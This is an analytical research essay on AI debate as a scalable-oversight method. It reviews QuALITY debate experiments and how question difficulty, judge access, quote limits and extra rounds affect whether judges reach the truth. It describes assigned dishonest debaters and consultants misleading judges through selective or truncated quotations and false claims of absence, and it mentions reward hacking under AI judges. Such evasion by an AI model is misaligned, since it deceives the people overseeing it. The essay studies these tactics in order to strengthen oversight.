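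Some evidence suggests that QuALITY-HARD mostly measures how hard it is to find the right passage. Pang and colleagues gave a small language model only about 300 words of each text. When a program chose the sentences most similar to the question, the model answered 40.0% of the development questions and 36.4% of the HARD ones correctly. When the program instead chose sentences similar to the correct answer, the model got 78.3% and 77.7%, and the gap shrank from 3.6 to 0.6 percentage points.

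This test overstates how useful excerpts are, because sentences that resemble the correct answer help to reveal it. Human readers scored 93.5% on a sample of the test questions, and Pang and colleagues took the remaining gap between them and the model as evidence that the questions require reasoning over the full text. But the model was weak by today's standards and may have misread excerpts that a person would have found sufficient.

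The spread of the evidence is how widely the passages that support an answer are scattered. A question with widely scattered evidence can still be easy to answer by skimming. "What is the tone like throughout the story?" concerns every page, but if the tone is consistent, a reader who skims two pages will probably get it right. Counting Harrow's nine lies requires finding all of them, which is hard in 40 seconds, and quoting them takes several turns. Neither question needs much interpretation.

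A claim of absence can be easy for a skimmer to check but hard for a judge who cannot see the text. In a randomly chosen example from the two-turn experiment, the question is what most concerns an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the correct answer said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A person with the text can search for "bounty" in a few seconds, but a judge without it has to rely on the opponent's failure to quote the word. The opponent argued that the masters were "likely bounty hunters from context clues", which a word search cannot rule out.

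In QuALITY, "never" can also refer to an excerpt rather than the full story, because Pang and colleagues truncated about 40% of the Gutenberg texts at around 6,000 words. An answer saying that something is never revealed can be correct even if the full story reveals it. This matters little for human debaters, who have only the excerpt. But Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 likely saw these stories in training, and a model that remembers the ending could make a statement that is true of the full story but false of the excerpt.

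Depth of inference is how far a reader must go beyond what the text states. One question in the one-turn experiment asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he did not realize he would be a celebrity at an elegant bar. The supporting quotations all come from one scene at the bar, where he is impressed by the place and surprised when a woman recognizes him. No line says that he is humble, so the judge has to infer it from what he does, but the debater can easily show the evidence. The opponent can draw a different inference from his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

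Questions that involve interpretation or symbolism are only slightly more common in QuALITY-HARD than among the EASY questions. Pang and colleagues labeled 500 questions by hand and found that 76 of the 251 HARD ones (30%) and 63 of the 249 EASY ones (25%) were of this kind.

A question is ambiguous if careful readers of the whole text could reasonably choose different answers. Timed annotators are more likely to fail ambiguous questions, so QuALITY-HARD ends up including some of them. When Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to new readers with no time limit, the readers' majority answer matched the marked answer on 97.0% of the EASY questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones. Careless mistakes probably explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it because the readers had no time limit.

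The table places some of these questions on each scale. The placements are rough judgments, except that both questions from published debates came from QuALITY-HARD and so had been measured as hard to answer by skimming.

| Question | Resists skimming | Spread of evidence | Claim of absence | Depth of inference | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gave Starre the right to the asteroid? | High | Low | No | Low | Low |
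| What most concerns the alien ship? | Low | Low | Yes | Low | Low |
| What showed that Si Pond was humble? | Medium | Low | No | High | Medium |
| What is the tone throughout the story? | Low | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| How often does Harrow lie? | High | High | Yes, that there is no tenth lie | Low | Low |
| What do the doctors in *Rx* specialize in? | High | Low | Yes | Low | High |

Comparing only "hard" and "easy" questions would average over these differences. If debate did badly on counting questions and well on questions like the one about the asteroid, the average would depend on how many of each happened to pass the filter.

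### The effect of requiring unanimity

Michael et al. and Khan et al. required every untimed reader to agree on the answer, which is reasonable because accuracy means little if the marked answer is wrong or debatable. But the requirement also removes questions that careful readers interpret differently, probably including many about themes, motives and implied meanings.

How many it removes depends on the number of readers. Suppose a certain share of careful readers would choose the marked answer, and a question's three or five readers are a random sample of careful readers.

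| Share of readers who would choose the marked answer | Chance that three readers all do | Chance that five readers all do |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% |

The filter removes most questions on which 40% of readers would disagree, along with some clear ones that one reader answered carelessly. It is much more lenient for questions with three readers. Michael and colleagues took 59% of their questions from the training set, where each question had three readers, and 41% from the development set, where each had five. Khan and colleagues took 400 questions for AI judges from the training set and 291 from the development set, so the filter lets more debatable questions into the first group.

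Unanimity among a few readers does not guarantee a correct answer either, as the marked answer in *Rx* shows.

The remaining questions are a favourable sample of whole-text conclusions. A question about a theme is kept only if all the readers preferred the same one of the four options, and they may have done so because the other three were poor, not because the theme was clear. When two debaters defend the correct answer and the best distractor, the honest debater usually has a reading that most people would accept after reading the story. Results on these questions are therefore weak evidence about debates in which two readings are nearly equally good, and it isn't obvious what a correct verdict would be in those debates.

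### Difficulty for judges

One could also measure difficulty by how well judges do without help. Khan and colleagues tested people who saw the question and two answers, but not the story or any arguments, and these people chose correctly 60% of the time. AI judges did so 48% of the time. The people did better than chance, so the wording of some questions or answers must have favoured the correct option. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges' starting probabilities were nearly always close to 50%. The two results are compatible, because a judge's slight preference can be right more often than not.

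Clues in the wording can also help judges answer four-option questions without any debate. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested got 43.3% of the questions right without seeing the text and 55.4% with excerpts, compared with 25% for random guessing. Experimenters who compare different kinds of question should measure accuracy without the text separately for each kind. If the correct answers to questions about themes sound more sophisticated than the wrong ones, judges could do well on them without learning anything from the debate.

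The difference between a judge's accuracy with and without the text measures how much the judge could gain from a perfect source of information. When Khan and colleagues gave the AI judge the full story, it was right 92.5% of the time, about 44 points more often than without it. This gap confirms that the debaters know something the judge doesn't, but it does not show whether they can convey it. Judges could score 50% without the text and 95% with it both on a question that one sentence settles and on a question about the tone of the whole story, but a debater can convey the needed information in one turn only for the first.

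Difficulty can also be measured by debating the same question several times and checking whether the verdicts agree. If some questions nearly always led judges to the truth and others nearly always misled them, verdicts on the same question would vary much less than verdicts overall. Michael and colleagues found no sign of this. In human debates, the variance of judges' correctness was 0.13 overall and averaged 0.15 within questions debated more than once. If each of these questions had exactly two debates, 0.15 would mean that the two verdicts differed on 30% of them. Independent verdicts that were each right 84% of the time would differ on 27%.

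As far as these data show, the choice of question did not strongly determine the outcome. The filters may have left questions of similar difficulty, or differences between judges and debaters may have been larger than differences between questions. With an average of only 1.45 debates per question, the data could also miss a moderate difference between questions.

Debates between models can be repeated many times, but researchers have mostly used them to compare debaters. Khan and colleagues note that some answers are easier to defend than others, so they have debaters swap sides and average the results. This works for ranking debaters, but it removes any difference in how easy the two answers are to defend. The same swapped debates could also show how often the correct answer wins on each question, regardless of which model defends it.

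### The debaters' own ratings

Debaters are the people best placed to say whether a quotation could settle a question, because they have studied the story and tried to prove their case. In Michael and colleagues' study, debaters rated the correctness of the marked answer from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning that the two answers were equally defensible. They gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. Michael and colleagues used these ratings to estimate the 92.5% ceiling for a perfect judge.

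The estimate counts each 3 as half right, which gives roughly 87% + 5% = 92%. Rounding probably explains the small difference. Michael and colleagues note that the true ceiling could be higher, because debaters and judges may guess which answer the question writer intended even when they think it is wrong.

Debaters doubted the marked answer in about 13% of their ratings, even though every untimed reader had chosen it, so agreement among readers had not removed all ambiguity. A debater who has to defend the other answer looks much harder for reasons to doubt the marked one and sometimes finds good ones, but may also be inclined to think the losing side was defensible.

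The debaters also rated the evidence that the story offers for each side, from "Nothing to latch onto" to "Clear & convincing", and separately rated how effectively each side had used that evidence. The separate ratings help to distinguish a question with little evidence from a debate in which someone argued badly. Combined with the rating of correctness, they could also identify answers that no quotation settles. If both debaters are certain that the marked answer is correct but say that the story offers little evidence for it, the answer may well rest on a claim of absence.

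The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Debaters gave them after learning the verdict, so those who lost may have blamed the story. A story could also be rated "clear and convincing" whether its evidence fits into 250 characters or needs ten separate passages.

Michael and colleagues also assigned their own tags for what caused judges' wrong verdicts. They tagged 13% of these debates as having a bad question, 8% as hinging on slight differences in meaning, and 4% as having a correct answer that requires large inferences or guesses beyond the text. There were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so these percentages represent three, two and one debates. Without tags for the correct verdicts, the figures cannot show how often each kind of question misleads a judge.

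Parrish and colleagues had two people outside the contest rate a sample of the arguments from the two-turn experiment. The raters scored each argument from 1 to 10 and, for some questions, noted whether the text would have supported a much more convincing one. Arguments for the correct answer scored higher on average than arguments for the wrong one, although the average for all arguments was above 7. Rating the best argument a text allows, rather than the one a debater wrote, can measure how easy an answer is to defend before any judge has seen it. The rater would still need to apply a quote limit to show whether that argument fits into a debate.

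## Whether truth's advantage shrinks on harder questions

Truth's advantage shrinks with difficulty if judges choose the correct answer less often on harder questions than on easier ones when the debates are otherwise the same. To test this, an experimenter would sort the questions by difficulty before the debates, keep the judges, debaters, quote limit and number of turns the same for both groups, and compare the judges' accuracy. The sorting should use one kind of difficulty at a time, such as how widely the evidence is spread, because mixing several kinds would average their different effects.

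The experimenter needs to know judges' accuracy without the text and also how often a perfect judge would agree with the marked answers in each group. Suppose judges score 84% on the easier questions and 74% on the harder ones, but a perfect judge would score 95% and 85%. The judges fall 11 points short in both groups, so the lower score on the harder questions reflects less reliable marked answers, not worse debates.

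The main debate experiments tested whether debate helps at all, and their headline figures are averages over all the questions. Their evidence about the effect of difficulty is mostly indirect.

### Judges who could read the text

In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, professional writers defended an answer in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotations. The judges, 194 crowd workers with 90 seconds per question, saw the text alone, the text and quotations, or the text, quotations and arguments. They did worst with the text alone and best with the text and quotations, so adding the arguments to the quotations did not help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, though this did not correlate with their accuracy.

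In the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges could also abstain. The sixteen judges were the more accurate half of a pilot group. At first a confident correct answer earned $0.60, a confident wrong answer cost $0.60 and an abstention earned $0.15, so judges did better to abstain when they were less than about 60% sure. The researchers later changed the amounts to raise that threshold to 75%. The table gives the judges' final answers. The last column leaves out abstentions.

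| Incentive | What judges saw besides the text | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Abstain below 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

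Arguments made judges slightly less accurate under the weaker incentive and made no difference under the stronger one. Neither effect was statistically significant.

The abstentions also give a rough idea of how accurate judges are on questions they find hard. Under the stronger incentive, judges who saw only quotations answered 11.9% fewer of the questions, and their share of correct answers fell by 8.1 points. If the questions were otherwise similar, these judges would have been right on about 68% of the additional questions they skipped. For judges who also read arguments, the same calculation gives 50%, no better than guessing. But the incentive changed partway through the experiment, so the questions and the judges' experience may have differed too.

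A more direct observation comes from Parrish and colleagues, who examined the writers' strategies on five questions for each of four stories. When one answer was clearly right and the other false, writers defending the right answer could point to facts in the text, which put their opponents at a strong disadvantage. On questions of general interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides seemed more evenly matched, and several raters thought these questions were to some extent debatable. The researchers suspect that such questions make reading comprehension especially difficult for debate.

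This is what debaters would see if truth's advantage shrank. But it is an impression from about 20 questions, with no separate accuracy figures for the two kinds. It also doesn't show whether the debates failed to bring out the truth about a story's mood or there was less truth to bring out.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The result barely changed (p = 0.049) when the analysis allowed for differences in skill between judges. Skill varied considerably, with the two best judges right in all 36 debates they judged and the better half of the judges each right at least 90% of the time. An experiment on difficulty should therefore give every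 judge the same mix of easier and harder questions.

Judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. This is encouraging for debate, but it suggests that few of the questions required judges to accumulate much evidence. The experiment is probably better evidence about answers that a few well-chosen passages can support than about whole-text conclusions.

The estimated ceiling of 92.5% implies that even a perfect judge would have disagreed with the marked answer in 11 or 12 of the 154 debates. The real judges were wrong in 24, so doubtful marked answers could account for almost half of the errors. Yet Michael and colleagues blamed a bad question for only three, which may mean that the true ceiling is higher. Harder questions are more likely to have doubtful marked answers, so a single ceiling for all questions cannot be used to work out how much of a fall in accuracy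 is due to debate itself.

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes. The counts below come from the published percentages, which correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. One verdict can have several tags.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater did not present important evidence when needed | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
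| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| The dishonest debater played to a false intuition of the judge's | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| The honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| The judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| The question had a false premise, or the marked answer was plainly wrong | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
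| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 3 (13%) | 2 (8%) |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| The opponent or judge exposed a false statement by the honest debater | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| The question turned on slight differences in meaning | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| The correct answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
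| The debate was hard to follow | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 (52%) |

For the consultancies, "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" mean the consultant in that role.

We can't tell from this table how much difficulty matters, because nobody counted the debates with implicit answers. Only one wrong verdict in a debate involved an implicit answer, while eleven involved a debater who failed to use the available evidence. But that one error means 80% accuracy if there were 5 debates with implicit answers, and 97% if there were 30. An error blamed on the debater can also result from a hard question, since an honest debater is more likely to leave out important evidence when it is scattered over ten pages or when no single line of it looks important.

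Verdicts on the same question varied about as much as verdicts overall, but this comparison could easily miss a large effect of difficulty. If judges were right 94% of the time on half of the questions and 74% on the other half, the overall variance would be 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134, and the average variance within a question would be 0.124. Even a 20-point gap in accuracy would therefore make the two variances differ by only 0.01.

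There are too few debates to measure such a small difference. The 154 debates covered about 106 questions, so at most about 48 questions had more than one debate. If each of those had two, the standard error of the within-question figure would be about 0.03, three times the size of the effect. The finding is therefore compatible with no effect of difficulty and with a very large one.

### Language models as debaters

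In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo and 60% of the time without one. AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without, so debate added 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge. With consultancy, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%.

Khan and colleagues also tagged wrong verdicts by cause. One cause, missing from the earlier list, was that the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, which applied to 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates. In 14%, the answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text, and a verdict could have both tags. The most common cause, in 67%, was that the honest debater chose quotes poorly. These percentages are consistent with a total of 57 wrong verdicts, of which about 15 would be on answers that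 were difficult to demonstrate with quotes.

These 15 errors could come from very few questions. The human judges gave roughly 480 verdicts on only 47 questions, about ten per question, so three questions on which judges did no better than guessing would produce about 15 errors. Debate could therefore work well on 44 questions and fail completely on three, and we couldn't tell from the average.

When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' verdicts on each question and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This seems to be evidence against the idea that some questions always mislead judges, since voting cannot correct an error that most voters make. But judges may still have been guessing on a few questions. Suppose they guess on three of the 47 questions and are right 90.6% of the time on the others, which averages to 88%. A majority of five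 independent judges would then be right on about 96% of all questions, compared with about 99% if every question were equally difficult. With 47 questions, that is a difference of one or two questions.

Judges' confidence gives another rough way to separate easy questions from hard ones. In the debates without questions from the judge, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. If overall accuracy was 88%, the remaining verdicts must have been correct about 77% of the time. Truth's advantage over chance was therefore about 44 points in the more confident group and 27 in the less confident one. However, judges report their confidence after the debate, so a clumsy argument about an easy question lowers it just as a hard question does.

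*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. It reports debates on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the questions came with a text that the judge could not see: QuALITY, another set about short articles, and a set of graduate-level science questions whose text explained the answer. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were weaker or equally strong models.

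In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater defends the answer the debater model gives when asked the question directly, and the opponent defends the other answer. They reused their existing debates for this, checking which side matched the model's own answer. This also sorts the debates by a kind of difficulty, because it separates questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Judges were right less often on the questions the model got wrong.

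So truth's advantage was smaller on the questions that were harder for the debaters. On the hidden-text questions, the model chose the wrong answer 12% of the time after reading the text, or on about 46 of 384 questions. These questions may have been difficult, and Kenton and colleagues explain a similar result in their consultancies the same way, but some may have had the wrong answer marked as correct. The honest debater on these questions also had to argue for an answer the model had not chosen, which may have weakened its case. The split measures difficulty for the debaters, but a claim of absence can be obvious to a debater and still be hard to show to a judge.

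If many questions in these two experiments had required debaters to build up quotations gradually, longer debates should have helped. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and that the weaker judges got noticeably worse with more. It seems that either few of these questions were limited by how much text a debater could show, or the judges could not use the additional text.

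### Trained debaters and weaker judges

In all these experiments the models followed instructions to debate, without being trained to do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment that trained models on QuALITY by having them debate copies of themselves. The training made their arguments more like those that a judge model had preferred, and improved judge accuracy by about 4%. Because that figure is an average over questions, the gain could have come from easy questions on which debaters stopped making careless mistakes, hard ones on which they learned to find better evidence, or both.

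*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also uses QuALITY debates about a text hidden from the judge, and has debaters swap sides, as Khan and colleagues did. It again reports a single judge accuracy figure for all the questions.

The same questions can be harder for a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI judge supplies the training signal, replacing the human ratings used in RLHF. The judge saw one model's answer (one turn), the answer and an opponent's criticism (two turns), or the answer, the criticism and a reply (three turns). Each additional turn helped keep a deliberately weakened judge's verdicts accurate during training. The model trained with the weakened judge and three turns was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and two turns.

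If harder questions lower accuracy in the same way weaker judges do, another turn of debate might recover some of the loss. But the turns in this experiment helped the judge follow the reasoning, including its mathematical details. On a question about a hidden story, the judge may follow all the reasoning and still not have seen the passages needed to answer it.

### Why different experiments cannot be compared

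It is tempting to look for an effect of difficulty by lining up the published accuracy figures.

| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge could read | Turns | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Professional writers | The text for up to five minutes, and quotations | 2 | 72%, with 7% abstaining | 75% with quotations alone, with 8% abstaining |
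| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly experienced debaters | Quotations | 2.7 on average | 84% | 74% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | 3 | 88% | 78% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | 3 | 76% | 54% in consultancy |

Khan and colleagues' judges scored four points higher than Michael and colleagues' judges, but almost everything differs between the rows, including how the questions were filtered. The gap therefore does not mean that Khan and colleagues' questions were easier or that GPT-4-Turbo debates better than people. Khan and colleagues chose their 21 judges from 30 people for agreeing with the other annotators and explaining their decisions well. Before the human trials, they also removed questions that did not work with only two answers, such as those with the option "none of the above", which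 probably eliminated some claims of absence.

The choice of wrong answer also matters. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer, while Kenton and colleagues used a random one, which is often easier to refute. The same question about a theme could therefore be hard in one experiment and easy in another.

Michael and colleagues warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with those of Parrish and colleagues, partly because the judges had different access to the text. Judges who can search the text may do well on a hard question even if the debate is poor.

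### How many debates a test would need

The number of debates required depends on the size of the fall. Suppose judges are right 84% of the time on easier questions, as in the human debates, and 74% on harder ones. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of debates needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

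where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.01, or about 256 debates per group. Smaller falls require many more.

| Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions | Debates needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 79% | about 940 |
| 84% | 74% | about 256 |
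| 84% | 69% | about 121 |
| 84% | 64% | about 72 |

Two groups of 256 would total 512 debates, more than the 413 debates and consultancies that Michael and colleagues collected between February and August 2023. If we split their 154 human debates into two equal groups, the chance of detecting a ten-point fall is about one in three, and the fall would have to be about 19 points for that chance to reach 80%. Finding no significant difference in these data would therefore be weak evidence that there was no fall.

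The formula assumes that the debates are independent, but they aren't if several share a question or a judge. It also assumes that the difficulty labels are correct. Suppose that 30% of the questions in each group belong in the other, which is plausible for a label as noisy as the QuALITY context rating. A true fall of ten points would then look like a fall of four, from 81% to 77%, and the experimenter would need about 1,600 debates per group. Sorting the questions carefully would probably cost less than running that many extra debates with people.

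There may already be nearly enough data for AI judges. Detecting a fall from 76% to 66% would take about 320 debates per group, so one debate on each of the 691 questions that Khan and colleagues used for AI judges would be enough if half of them were hard. The larger of their two sets, with 400 questions, could be used alone to detect a fall of about 13 points. These tests would measure how well AI judges handle harder questions, and people may do better or worse.

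### Whether better debaters would remove the fall

The error analyses offer some support for the view that better debaters will solve the problem. In the human debates, 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts involved evidence that the honest debater had failed to present. If better debaters corrected all of these and nothing else changed, judges would be right in 141 of 154 debates, or 92%, almost exactly the estimated ceiling. In the debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, two-thirds of the wrong verdicts involved poorly chosen quotations, often when the story contained a line that clearly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim. On this view, the main difficulty is finding the right passage, and AI systems will improve at that.

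Accuracy improved with better debaters. Michael and colleagues found 78% accuracy with GPT-4 debaters and 84% with human debaters, although the difference was not significant. Khan and colleagues compared debaters of varying skill and found that more persuasive ones led AI judges to the correct answer more often. They measured skill by how often a debater convinced the judge, whichever side it defended, so a high score does not simply reflect being right. More skilled debaters also had a larger advantage when defending the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues found the same on questions with a hidden text, but the effect was smaller, and there was no clear trend on the other questions.

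But better debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. According to Khan and colleagues, language models often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, probably because their training rewards honesty. These concessions raise judge accuracy without showing that debate works. Khan and colleagues used tempting wrong answers partly to avoid this, since models are more willing to defend an answer when the story is ambiguous. If so, concessions by current models may inflate truth's advantage most on easy questions, and the advantage would shrink on ambiguous ones for a reason unrelated to quotations.

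The error tags also can't show that a better debater would have won. Someone who reads the transcript and the story afterwards can usually name a passage that the honest debater should have used, but the dishonest debater might have had an answer to it. "Poor choice of quotes" is a fair criticism only if a better choice existed within the limit, and one may not have existed for the 15 or so verdicts that Khan and colleagues tagged as difficult to demonstrate with quotes.

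Debater skill should help more with some hard questions than with others. Refuting a false claim of absence requires finding a counter-quote, which a more skilled debater is more likely to do. In the earlier model of a judge who accepts any claim that the opponent fails to refute, raising the honest debater's chance of producing the counter-quote from 70% to 90% raises accuracy from 85% to 95%. Strong debaters may well bring accuracy on these questions close to accuracy on ordinary ones.

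Truth's advantage seems likely to shrink on whole-text conclusions that rest on many weak hints, though the published accuracy figures do not show by how much. A skilled debater can choose passages better, but that does not make equally weak passages any stronger, and the judge still has to estimate how much weight each one deserves. Barnes describes readers who cannot say why they think a text implies something, which suggests another limit to what skill can do. Parrish and colleagues observed that the two sides' cases were more balanced on interpretive questions, which also suggests a smaller advantage for truth.

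If the fall is due to weak debaters, the gap between easier and harder questions should close as debaters improve. If it is due to the quote limit or the kind of knowledge involved, the gap should remain, or widen as better debaters reach the ceiling on the easier questions first. A test would need both weaker and stronger debaters to debate easier and harder questions. Suppose weaker debaters lead judges to the correct answer 84% of the time on easier questions and 74% on harder ones, and stronger debaters reach 90% on both. Detecting that the gap closed would take about 400 debates in each of the four groups, or 1,600 in all.

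That is too many for most experiments with people, but Khan and colleagues have already run much of what a version with AI judges would need. In their debates between copies of the same model, debaters of many skill levels argued over the same 400 questions. Sorting those verdicts by whether a quotation could settle the question would be an easy first test that needs no new debates.

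## Changes to the debate rules for answers no quotation settles

Experimenters can change the rules that limit even skilled debaters. Judges could ask better questions or search the text, debaters could have more turns or more room for quotations, and some debates could end without a verdict.

### Questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions in which participants went over cases that had gone wrong. Most of the advice concerns consultancies, where the judge has no opponent to do the probing. Since a dishonest consultant can simply deny that there is evidence for the other answer, the participants suggested other requests:

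- Ask for evidence *against* the other answer, which makes it harder to say that the story contains nothing relevant.
- Describe how the story would go if the other answer were correct, and let the consultant try to disprove it.
- Ask for the text around a quotation, by position number.
- Ask for passages from parts of the story that the consultant has not covered, even at random, and have the consultant explain them.
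- Use the whole quote limit on one block from the beginning of the story and one from the end.

When one answer claims that something is absent from the text, asking for evidence against the other answer helps the judge test only the consultant who says it is present. Suppose one answer is that Harrow left the navy after a court martial and the other is that the story never explains why he left. A consultant defending the court martial can disprove the other answer only if the story contains the explanation, so the request separates honest consultants from dishonest ones. A consultant defending "never explains" has nothing to quote whether that answer is right or wrong, so the judge learns nothing when the consultant fails to produce a quotation.

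Asking for surrounding text helps more when a quotation misleads by omission. Such requests decided the *Muck Man* consultancy, though the consultant resisted for several rounds. In the first speech, the consultant quoted "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked for more of the passage and received a paraphrase, then asked again and received only the beginning of the same sentence.

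After the fifth speech, the judge asked for the text between the first quotation and a later one. The first quotation ended at position 844, but the consultant's reply began at 866, so the judge asked for the missing text. The consultant quoted its beginning and end but skipped the middle, which said that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge insisted on seeing the middle. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell from 65% to 40% after the partial reply and to 10% after the complete one.

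The judge had to ask five times, and later cited the consultant's evasiveness as a reason for the verdict. The judge continued eight times, which lowered the final score by 0.40 points to about −0.55. If the judge had stopped after the fifth speech, when they were 75% sure of the wrong answer, the score would have been −2.20. Few judges did this well. The average score in human consultancies was −1.24, worse than guessing 50/50 at the start.

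The position numbers helped because the missing words lay between two passages the judge had already seen. A passage that refutes a claim of absence could be anywhere in the text. In the consultancy about *The Cool War*, the line about the planted invoice was in the middle of the story, but the judge asked for the first 500 characters and then the last 500. Neither block mentioned the Cubans, and the judge stayed close to 50%.

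### Sampling the text at random

A random request has a known chance of finding the passage, whatever the consultant does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who reviews an AI's claim through a series of small checks. In its example, a conference organizer checks a schedule against one of its J requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J.

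An average story in the human debates contains 56 blocks of 500 characters. If only one block refutes a claim of absence, a judge who reads blocks at random must read 54 of them to have at least a 95% chance of finding it. In the model, each additional check also gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the judge mistakes a harmless block for a refutation 1% of the time, a true claim survives 54 checks only 58% of the time.

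Sampling is better suited to claims about a story's tone, where the evidence is spread widely. If ten of the 56 blocks contradict such a claim, a random sample of five will include at least one of those ten 64% of the time. The judge also sees blocks that neither debater chose. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their model with human reviewers. In their simulations with language models, answers that were not revised after questioning were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

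### Whether questions help in a debate

In debates, the opponent already has a reason to ask most of these questions. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment between rounds or only read a finished transcript. AI judges did no better when another model questioned the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that judges' questions had no significant effect in preliminary tests on tasks that the judge could see in full.

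These are averages over all questions, and Khan and colleagues' comparison used only 47. A judge who can ask "does the story mention farmers?" might do much better on the few questions that depend on a claim of absence, and the average would barely change. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect judges' questions to fix debates about such claims.

### A guaranteed reply

A third of the wrong verdicts in the human debates came after a single round or immediately after the judge had changed sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in each case, or giving judges a stronger incentive to be correct. In the debate about *The Avenger*, the judge remarked that they would not normally decide after one round but expected no follow-up. If a second round had been required, the judge would have known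 to expect one.

The extra round matters most for claims of absence, because the opponent's silence is evidence only if the opponent had a chance to reply. Suppose a debater claims in the opening that the story never says why Harrow left the navy, and the judge thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If the debate ends there, the judge's expected score is −1. If the opponent can reply, and would quote a contradicting passage 70% of the time when one exists, the expected score rises to about −0.51 before the penalty. The round therefore improves the expected score by about 0.49, while the penalty is 0.05. The improvement would still exceed the penalty if the opponent found an existing passage only 10% of the time.

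A reply to a claim of absence can contain a new claim of absence, which then needs its own reply. In a debate of fixed length, anything a debater first claims in the last round goes unanswered. Khan and colleagues' debates have this weakness, because both debaters write the third and final round at the same time. One remedy is to let the final speech answer earlier claims but make no new ones. Another is to keep the debaters uncertain about when the debate will end. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always argue as if another turn might follow.

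Further rounds have not raised accuracy in debates between models, although Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds helped in consultancy, where consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change. However, the critic in their experiment read the proposed answer before responding, so its first speech was already a reply. Their tasks were also programming problems and visual puzzles, where the judge can check an objection directly. Still, the results fit the view that the first reply adds more than any later one.

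### More room for quotations

A larger quote limit would help most with conclusions that rest on many weak hints, and hardly at all with claims of absence.

Human debaters left more than a quarter of the quotation limit unused on average. It restricted them mainly when a judge asked for a particular passage. In the debate about *The Cool War*, the judge wanted a whole conversation, but the debater replied that it was too long and quoted parts of it. A simple change would be to exempt passages that the judge requests. Michael and colleagues note that different kinds of questions may need different limits.

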